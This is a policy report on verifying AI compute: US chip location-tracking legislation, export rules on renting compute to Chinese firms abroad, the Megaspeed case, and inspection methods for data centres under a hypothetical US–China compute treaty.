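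The committee's version of the Chip Security Act does not require tracking, despite its reputation as a tracking law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main terms. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce chooses the mechanism, which could be timed replies or periodic site audits. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed American companies that control the chips to certify that none are missing.

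Companies would have to tell BIS if a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. This requirement is sensible because a smuggled chip is unlikely to transmit a location in China, but the missing confirmation would eventually trigger a report.

The timetable is slow for chips that become outdated in a few years. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, the first, basic requirement will be due by December 2027. The original version of the bill set a 180-day deadline for it. Commerce would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and two more to impose them, so they might not be required until the end of 2030. Under the committee's wording, a chip already in a foreign data centre would not need a mechanism until it changed hands or crossed a border.

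### Cost and security

Timed replies are cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSIS gives a similar figure for the software but adds $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers. Burga's figures imply a price of $25,000 for an H100, so the most expensive network would cost as much each year as 500 chips. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that timed replies were the cheapest of the bill's main options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

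The government's costs would also be small. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. The office also found that the bill's costs to the private sector would fall below a legal threshold of $214 million a year, but that calculation leaves out the cost of mechanisms that companies must adopt to get an export licence. New hardware could be expensive. CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million and says that major changes usually take two to three years.

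The main security objection is that a chip that regularly contacts an outside server gives attackers another way in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the owner would control the software, which would be transparent and use channels that data centres already rely on. That answers the fear of hidden access fairly well, but an owner who controls the software can also switch it off. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that it would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

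A clause in the July 2025 draft of the bill provides that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or any other feature that may hinder the chip's functions. Supporters also say that the bill prohibits kill switches, but the clause they cite does not necessarily forbid them.

### Easier exports for more secure chips

In 2025, Burga proposed tying the limit on licence-free chip exports to the chips' security features. An exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule let each company in certain countries buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. For the countries with the highest smuggling risk, he would have cut this to 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, unless BIS had certified the chips as highly secure. A chip could qualify if it was costly to tamper with and either proved its location or became much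 less useful in a forbidden place.

The approach is attractive because it would give manufacturers a commercial reason to invent better protection. Burga cites a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough. Cloud companies then advertised that they met the standard. Some chip buyers seem willing to make a similar bargain. An executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

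The United States has since rescinded the Diffusion Rule, but the idea would work with other export limits. Burga would not extend it to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the protections. A reciprocal limit on compute would face the same problem, since it would have to rely on such devices in countries whose governments might try to cheat.

### The H20 dispute

In spring 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Foster planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act covered only tracking, though its original version also required a study of features that could slow a chip down.

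On 31 July 2025, a few weeks after the US government had reversed a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back doors, or hidden means of access, in the chip. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and "can remotely shut down the technology" (quoted in Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that the H20 had any back doors.

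The accusation rested on proposals by American experts and politicians to add such features to future chips, which was thin evidence that the H20 already had them. The denial did not settle the matter, because an outsider cannot easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains nothing hidden. Later events gave Beijing more reason to worry about what might come next. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence and confirmed that it could show which country a chip was in. Foster now plans a bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence before going online.

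China barred imports of the H20 later in 2025, but it is unclear how much the alleged back doors influenced the decision, because Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. In 2026 it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Beijing probably would not have let three of its most important technology companies depend on the chips if it had been convinced that Washington could switch them off. Even if the security concern was sincere, it may have served mainly as an argument for buying Chinese chips.

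Eastland reports that by the autumn Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. CSIS warns that tracking could also drive away buyers elsewhere, and compares tracking with the Clipper chip of the 1990s, a US encryption device whose keys the government would have held. Foreign competitors used the Clipper chip to market their own products as more private.

### Why one government's device does not reassure the other

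Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap their compute, and every Nvidia chip in both countries responded to landmark servers run by Nvidia. The United States would get useful evidence about the Nvidia chips in China, but China would have to rely on an American company's list of the chips in the United States, with no way to check whether Nvidia had left some out. The manufacturer also installs the chips' signing keys, and if it kept copies, it could produce valid signatures for chips that were somewhere else or did not exist.

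China would have the same advantage with Huawei's chips. Exchanging reports would not solve the problem, because each side would still rely on evidence from the other's manufacturer. The Chip Security Act would not provide even this exchange, because it covers chips that leave the United States. Chips in American data centres would not report their location to anyone.

Each government would also worry about security. The location of a large cluster may be a military secret, and a channel that sends location reports might also send other data or receive commands.

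### Designs for two governments

The simplest remedy is to report less. A landmark server could record only whether a chip was inside the permitted country, and an independent body could publish a total without naming sites. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a design in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm that they are still together, without disclosing where. If an inspector had counted the group once, later confirmations would show that nobody had split it up. The two states would still need to check its location occasionally, because the whole group could have been moved.

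Limited reports are useful only if both sides believe that the hardware sends nothing more. Each side could examine the chip's design, then have its own laboratory check randomly chosen finished chips against that design. But Nvidia and Huawei would probably not want to let a rival state inspect their most valuable processors. Scher and Thiergart mention an alternative, a second processor alongside the AI chip that would handle the location reports. It could be small and simple enough for both countries to inspect, while the AI chip's design stayed secret. Inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody could detach the second processor and leave it reporting from one place while the AI chip was moved to another.

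The two states could also share control of the keys. Each would install its own secret key in the second processor, and a reply would count only if it carried both signatures. An American manufacturer that kept a copy of the American key still could not forge a reply without the Chinese key. Someone who extracted both keys from the device could still forge replies.

Software updates could likewise require both governments' approval, so that neither could secretly add a kill switch. But either government could then block an urgent security repair. To prevent deadlock, a neutral body could hold a third key, and any two of the three keys would be enough to approve an update. The neutral body and one government could then overrule the other, which neither superpower is likely to accept for a device inside its most important data centres.

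The most ambitious proposals are for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which Petrie and colleagues set out in 2024. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a secure processor would accompany each AI chip and enforce agreed rules. It could control which other chips the AI chip connects to, or save copies of its memory to help verify what it is computing. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. A fault in the enclosure could therefore destroy an expensive chip whose owner had done nothing wrong. The device could enforce a limit as well as report a breach, but it would also have the power that Chinese regulators accused Nvidia of hiding in the H20, so shared control would matter far more than it does for location reports.

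In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They included FlexHEG among the mechanisms whose development must start early, and judged that most of the verification methods they studied needed years of research. They also doubted that the security features of existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state.

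A more immediate suggestion is for international inspectors to count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to check that none leave. This could begin at once if both governments agreed to admit the inspectors. Location reports from the chips could then replace some of the routine checks as each side became satisfied with the hardware.

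## Checking who rents compute in third countries

A company in Beijing that cannot legally import a chip can rent it from a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and use it to train a model, even if the chip passes every location check. To limit a rival's compute, a state therefore has to know who rents the chips as well as where they are. Often both the data centre and the customer are outside its territory.

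### Renting what a firm may not import

In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule was not explicit about whether this included a Chinese company that only rented the chips. BIS had earlier advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres multiplied in Southeast Asia, where Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

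The US government may have deliberately allowed Chinese companies to rent compute in third countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that cloud access gave the government insight into Chinese technology companies' activities, as well as sales for American firms and leverage for later. The insight matters for verification because the United States can learn more about a company renting compute in Johor than about a buyer of smuggled chips in Shanghai.

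ChinaTalk estimates that compute rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026. Its April estimate, made before it rebuilt its model, was more than a third. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models (those with more than 2,000 chips), it puts the share at a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The estimates draw partly on Epoch AI's data on individual data centres. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, but ChinaTalk describes those tenants only as likely to be Chinese.

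ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and they are hard to reconcile with other estimates. If 1.2 million H100-equivalents are a fifth of China's supply, the total is about 6 million, but IFP forecast 4.6 million for 2026. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Blackwell hardware in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers must have rented or smuggled those chips, but the signs do not show whether they were rented or smuggled.

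### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for what others call AI, and it covers ordinary AI chips of the Hopper and Blackwell generations, such as the H100.

A supplier now needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, plus Macau. For the H100, the threshold works out at

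12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 chips.

About 200 of the fastest Blackwell chips would also reach the threshold. This is low, at less than 0.3 per cent of xAI's Colossus cluster in 2025, and it covers many data centres that only run models as well as those that train them.

Lawyers describe the threshold differently. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes it as covering the compute a data centre supplies to restricted "companies", while Katten refers to compute for a single company. Ten Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold if BIS adds their chips together, but not if it counts each tenant separately.

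BIS adds together data centres that share workloads. If three linked sites each give a Chinese company 400 H100s, they count as one site with 1,200. A visitor to one of the buildings might see no sign of the link, because software can connect sites that are far apart.

Under the rule, the ultimate parent of the company that signs the contract also matters. Apex Enterprise Solutions, for example, is a Singapore company. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* traces its ownership through a Cayman Islands holding company to Alibaba Group Holding, also a Cayman company. Checking only where these companies are incorporated would miss the connection to China, but the rule goes by headquarters, and Alibaba's are in Hangzhou.

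Tracing a customer's owners is not always enough, because the rule also covers customers from unrestricted countries if they train or supply models for Chinese companies. An operator might know who owns its customer but not whom the customer is working for.

BIS expects suppliers to obtain the data centre's know-your-customer records, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership of its customers, so they cannot protect themselves by not asking. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Like the 2022 deadlines for end-use checks, this presumption penalises silence. It will also cause false alarms, since an operator may withhold information only to keep a promise of confidentiality to its customers.

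The obligation continues after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys 5,000 H100s for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. No chip moves and the owner stays the same, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Thailand, and the operator needs a licence for it. A supplier that ships without a licence has to warn the buyer of this requirement in writing.

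BIS is using its authority over goods to control a service. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals. According to Katten, these are rentals where a restricted company buys the capacity or accounts for more than half of its remote use. An operator accused of breaking the 2023 rule could cite BIS's earlier advice in its defence.

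### Exemptions and deadlines

The rule exempts compute that a company uses only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users. A system that generates text, images, software or other new material does not qualify. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it gets and what checks the supplier made.

This exemption could be large. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Recommender systems rank videos, but the same chips can train a language model, and a site visit would not reveal the switch. Katten says the exemption conflicts with the rule's preamble, under which operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

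Data centres that already supply a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS has not defined "significant volume", although 12,000,000 TPP is a reasonable guess.

The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whoever will rent the compute. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. BIS will judge other applications case by case, taking into account how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with the United States.

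The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. The legal difficulty, according to Carnegie, is that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if it has a foreign parent.

### Who checks the tenant

BIS depends on three other parties to find out who uses a data centre. Each has different information and has reasons to investigate, but also reasons not to investigate too closely.

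| Who checks | What it can see | Its interests |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | Its buyer, and the customer records that the data centre hands over | Wants the sale, but risks penalties |
| Data-centre operator | Contracts and payments, and user accounts if it runs the servers | Wants the rent, but also needs future chips |
| Host government | Customs files, company registers, buildings and power use | Wants investment and a reputation that keeps chips coming |
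| BIS | Licence applications, exporters' reports and intelligence; sites if the host agrees | Wants compliance, but has few officials |

The operator is closest to the tenant, but some operators know more than others. A cloud company that runs its own servers can see which accounts use them, while a colocation operator supplies only the building, power and cooling for its customers' servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* that colocation operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the compute. Most are also bound by confidentiality agreements, and until now Malaysia had not required them to disclose their customers.

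Malaysia's government knows less than the country's data-centre operators. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked the United States and Nvidia to identify the buyers, and told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). Malaysia plans a law that would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of controlled chips they import. The digital ministry expects to present its data-centre bill in 2027, probably after the American deadline in February.

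Malaysia has promised to comply with the US rule, but it has much to lose. Data centres and cloud projects made up 123.5 billion of the 350.4 billion ringgit in investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the restrictions could cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case. Johari has said the ministry will notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicates its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

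Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says in The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that the government knows exactly how data centres there deploy their chips. But Nvidia books 22 per cent of its sales revenue in Singapore and only 1 per cent of its chips are used there, because most of the chips go straight to other countries. Singapore will help American officials check chip use on its territory, but it does not enforce American export controls. It is working on an arrangement under which, in Wong's words, "America can do its own enforcement" (The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

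Information also flows poorly between these governments. Wong says that Singapore asked Washington for information on Megaspeed but did not get all of it.

BIS can reward countries that cooperate. In July 2026 it allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced chips there without a licence, citing, among other reasons, the country's commitment to prevent diversion (BIS's *News and Updates* (2026)). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements. These incentives can persuade a government to look for violations, but also to play down what it finds, because the whole country might lose access to chips if there is evidence of widespread diversion.

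### The Megaspeed investigation

American officials have confirmed only an outline of the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) says that Commerce began investigating possible export violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents visited it with Singaporean law enforcement officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments promise to act on any crime that "may have occurred", but do not say that one did.

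Singapore had begun its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases in February 2025. It later gave the chief executive a stern warning for knowingly providing the police with inaccurate information. By mid-2025, the exporter, the host government and BIS had all looked into Megaspeed, but in November 2026 Singapore was still trying to find out who had used the chips Megaspeed bought.

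On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, citing a risk of diversion. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. One of the six is Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba calls Apex's listing "erroneous" and denies that Apex ever diverted chips. The Straits Times found corporate records showing that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment to Apex as security in June 2024. An exporter can use such a record to spot a Chinese customer behind a Southeast Asian buyer, but the record does not prove diversion. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites a person familiar with the deal who said Apex had paid in advance to rent compute, a common arrangement in the industry.

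### The dispute in Washington

The listing came 17 months after the site visit, and politicians of both parties have questioned the delay. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter of 15 November in which the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions despite repeated national security warnings. Two days before the letter, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had complained publicly that Megaspeed was still not on the list. The departments' joint statement defends Commerce's work but gives no reason for the delay.

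BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Bessent pushed the rule through.

The dispute matters because Commerce still has to apply the rule. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year, and it has not said what factors it will consider for data centres with Chinese tenants. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 per cent of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half of the rented compute would delay it by five or six months. Uncertainty about how much the rule will stop accounts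 for about half of the spread in the model's results. The delay in Chinese AI capabilities, which the model does not measure, would probably be shorter than the delay in compute.

BIS has shown that it can block large requests. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s, roughly equal to all the compute China rents, in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without action. But refusing a Chinese company that applies in its own name is much easier than finding one that uses a reseller.

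### China's objection

China's commerce ministry, which has threatened countermeasures, says the United States has "arbitrarily interfered" in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The foreign ministry calls the rule "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)).

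The complaint has some merit. When a Malaysian operator rents compute to a Chinese company, neither party is American and the service is provided outside the United States. The United States claims authority over the rental because of the chips' origin, and can enforce that claim because the operator will want more chips. But China attaches similar conditions to its own controlled exports. The two governments disagree more about how far such conditions should extend than about whether a seller may impose them.

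### Counting compute abroad under a reciprocal limit

Suppose the United States and China each agreed to a limit of 5 million H100-equivalents. If the limit applied only to chips on their own territory, China could reach it at home and rent another 1.2 million abroad, exceeding the limit by 24 per cent without breaking the agreement. American companies could do the same with data centres in Malaysia or the Gulf. An effective limit would have to include the compute that each country's companies use abroad.

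The two states would then have to decide whose limit a rented chip counts towards. Assigning it to the country where it is located would be easiest to verify, because inspectors could count the chips in each building, but Malaysia would also have to accept a limit, or companies from both powers could expand there. Assigning the chip to the tenant's home country would fit the purpose of the agreement better, but verifiers would need customer records. Tenants can also change much faster than chips move, so a list of tenants from March may be out of date by April. Verifiers could instead ask for each customer's average use over a month. If a Chinese company rented 10,000 H100s for half of the month, 5,000 would count towards China's limit.

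Either method would need the consent of countries outside the rivalry. The United States can press for access by withholding chips, but China has no comparable leverage over an American cloud company in Johor. China would depend on Malaysia to let verifiers in, and might not accept figures that Malaysia gave to the United States first. A host state could report to both powers at once, or to an independent body, and might ask for guaranteed chip supplies in return. It would have little reason to favour either side's limit, but it would earn money from the tenants it was counting.

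## Inspecting data centres without exposing their secrets

Even a perfect count of a country's chips would not show what those chips are computing. Suppose the United States and China agree to declare all their large clusters and to keep every training run below 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit would allow runs up to about two and a half times as large.

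To check compliance, each side would need evidence from inside the other's data centres. But the same chips may also be used to serve paying customers, train products that a company wants to keep secret, or do work for an intelligence agency. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the task into verifying that declared uses of compute follow the rules and verifying that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared uses could take place at hidden sites or during spare hours at declared ones.

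### Counting chips and watching them

Each government would first declare its clusters, the chips in them and the large training runs it planned. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. However, a declaration makes cheating easier to prove. If inspectors find 20,000 chips at a site that China did not declare, they have found a breach without having to establish what the chips were doing.

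Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and compare serial numbers with the list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, although inspections leave gaps in monitoring between visits.

Seals and cameras can cover the gaps. A seal is a tag or wire that someone has to break to open a door or remove a rack. According to figures that Scher and colleagues quote, the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. In a data centre, cameras facing the doors and racks would reveal little about the work, because a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. For the same reason, the footage would do little to prove that the work was permitted.

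### Accounting for chip-hours

The operator would record the work that each group of chips did each hour. Verifiers would check the record and work out whether the unexplained hours were enough for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

An H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. At half of that speed, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic for training, one chip-hour supplies

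0.5 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations,

so a run of 10²⁵ takes about 2.8 million chip-hours.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s supplies 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If its operator cannot explain 4 per cent of them, the gap is 2.9 million hours, which is enough for a forbidden run. A gap of 1 per cent would be too small in one month but enough over four, because developers can pause training and resume it later. The two states would therefore have to add up unexplained hours across months and sites. Honest operators would also have gaps, since chips fail and stand idle. Verifiers would have to check that chips recorded as idle really were.

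### Re-running a sample of the work

An operator could falsify its record, so verifiers need a way to test it. They could rerun a random sample of the declared work. No developer will hand its code and data to a rival government, so designers of these checks have looked for ways to test the work without revealing it.

As each job runs, equipment in the data centre computes a hash of the data, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The verifier receives only the hashes and cannot work out the data from them. Weeks later, it picks some hashes at random, and the operator takes the data behind them to a facility that both governments have inspected and guard together. Computers there recompute the hashes to confirm that they match the data, repeat the job's calculations and report only whether the result agrees with the record. *Verification for International AI Governance*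 (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls this facility a neutral, mutually verified data centre. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes disconnecting the facility's computers from all outside networks.

The sampling works well because the operator must give the verifier hashes of its records before it knows which ones will be checked, and cannot alter them afterwards. A company that expects a visit from BIS, by contrast, has time to prepare. The chance of finding a false record follows the same formula as for random visits to buyers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that falsified 0.1 per cent of its records. If every record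 covered the same amount of work, falsifying that share would hide only 72,000 of 72 million chip-hours, far too few for a forbidden run.

Running the same program twice on the same data can give slightly different results, partly because chips may add numbers in a different order. Verifiers who repeat a calculation would therefore have to tolerate small differences to avoid accusing honest operators, which would give dishonest ones some room to cheat.

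It also matters who makes the equipment that computes the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and would contain no processor that both sides have to trust. Passive splitters would copy the light in the optical fibres, so the operator could see every bit sent to the verifier and confirm that the verifier received only hashes. Some parts of ordinary network traffic have to contain random numbers, in which a cheat could hide a message. The two sides would generate those numbers jointly, so that neither could choose them. The designers have not built a demonstration device yet, but they expect one to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

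The device would record what entered and left the data centre. It could not directly stop a forbidden run inside, but it would make it hard to take the finished model out unnoticed. This matters because the checks on past work are slow. An operator using all 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in 28 hours, long before anyone re-ran a sample of that week's work.

### Telling training from other work

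Limiting data flow between groups of chips could prevent a large training run instead of exposing it afterwards. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange updates to it. Inference (running a finished model) sends out mostly text, which needs far less bandwidth. Verifiers could, for example, allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. One group of 128 H100s would need about two and a half years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

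Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. Its main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication. The limits would also block legal training, so they suit sites that declare only inference.

Another option is to recognise training from the electricity a chip uses. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the step that updates the model, which inference lacks.

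They then disguised training as inference in four ways. An improved classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings of three disguises that were new to it. For the fourth it caught between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model, and an extra test raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the method by building a monitor from recordings of permitted work alone, on an H200, and flagging anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But it depends heavily on those recordings. If they are incomplete, it may raise false alarms almost constantly, and if the operator has tampered with them, it may miss training without any sign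 of trouble. A verifier can run some known training to test the alarm, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every kind of tampering.

One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but the rate would matter in a large data centre. If each of 100,000 chips gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, verifiers would receive about 11,000 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms and look for simultaneous alarms from thousands of chips, because a run near the limit needs many chips working together. Some false alarms would remain, since an innocent software update might also trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once.

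A meter on the data centre's main power cable would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and communicating, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm. From five minutes of data, it recognised at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detector caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, 100 data centres that were not training AI would produce a false alarm about every ten days. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute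 to produce an equally good model.

These figures come from simulated power data, and the detector responds to any load that has a similar rhythm. Recognising training also doesn't show how many operations a run has used. At a site that had declared legal training, verifiers would learn nothing new from an alarm and would still need the chip-hour accounts.

### Looking for undeclared sites

A state can look for another state's hidden data centres without permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) uses the arms-control term "national technical means" for methods that need little or no access, such as satellite imaging. Large data centres are easy to spot from above, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power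 about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

This is not good enough for the test case. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in 12 days, and 1,000 would need about four months. The gap would also widen as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall to a third each year. At that rate, after two years a hidden site with about 1,100 chips could produce a model that would have taken 10,000 at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the amount of compute that matters shrinks, the search for hidden sites will fail before the monitoring of known sites or new chips does.

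Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources, had located the data centres housing only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, though it had traced 15.7 million to their owners. It was looking only for very large sites, and an intelligence agency could find many more. Electricity records could also help, though the host government may control them. A register of new chips would narrow the search.

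Baker and colleagues also suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff, and note that the success of whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Like satellites, whistleblowers are less likely to reveal small sites than large ones. If each person at a secret site has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent with 200 people but only 18 per cent with 20. This calculation assumes that they decide independently, which is doubtful if they all fear the same security service.

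A government may be reluctant to show the other side evidence that its intelligence agencies gathered from intercepted messages or recruited sources, because doing so could expose the source. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that one party names, is a more usable way to follow up a suspicion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes such inspections for data centres, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

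### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty that includes most of these checks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI, and the treaty's limits are much stricter than those in the test case.

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who may not take away any data. Article V gives each country 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and submit a register, which it must update at least every 90 days. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction.

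Under Article VII, the parties accept continuous checks on how the chips are used. The methods include resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, re-runs of declared work and limits on data flow. If these cannot provide enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. This encourages the owner to cooperate, because it loses the use of its chips if the evidence is inconclusive. However, a state that wanted to slow its rival would be tempted to remain unsatisfied.

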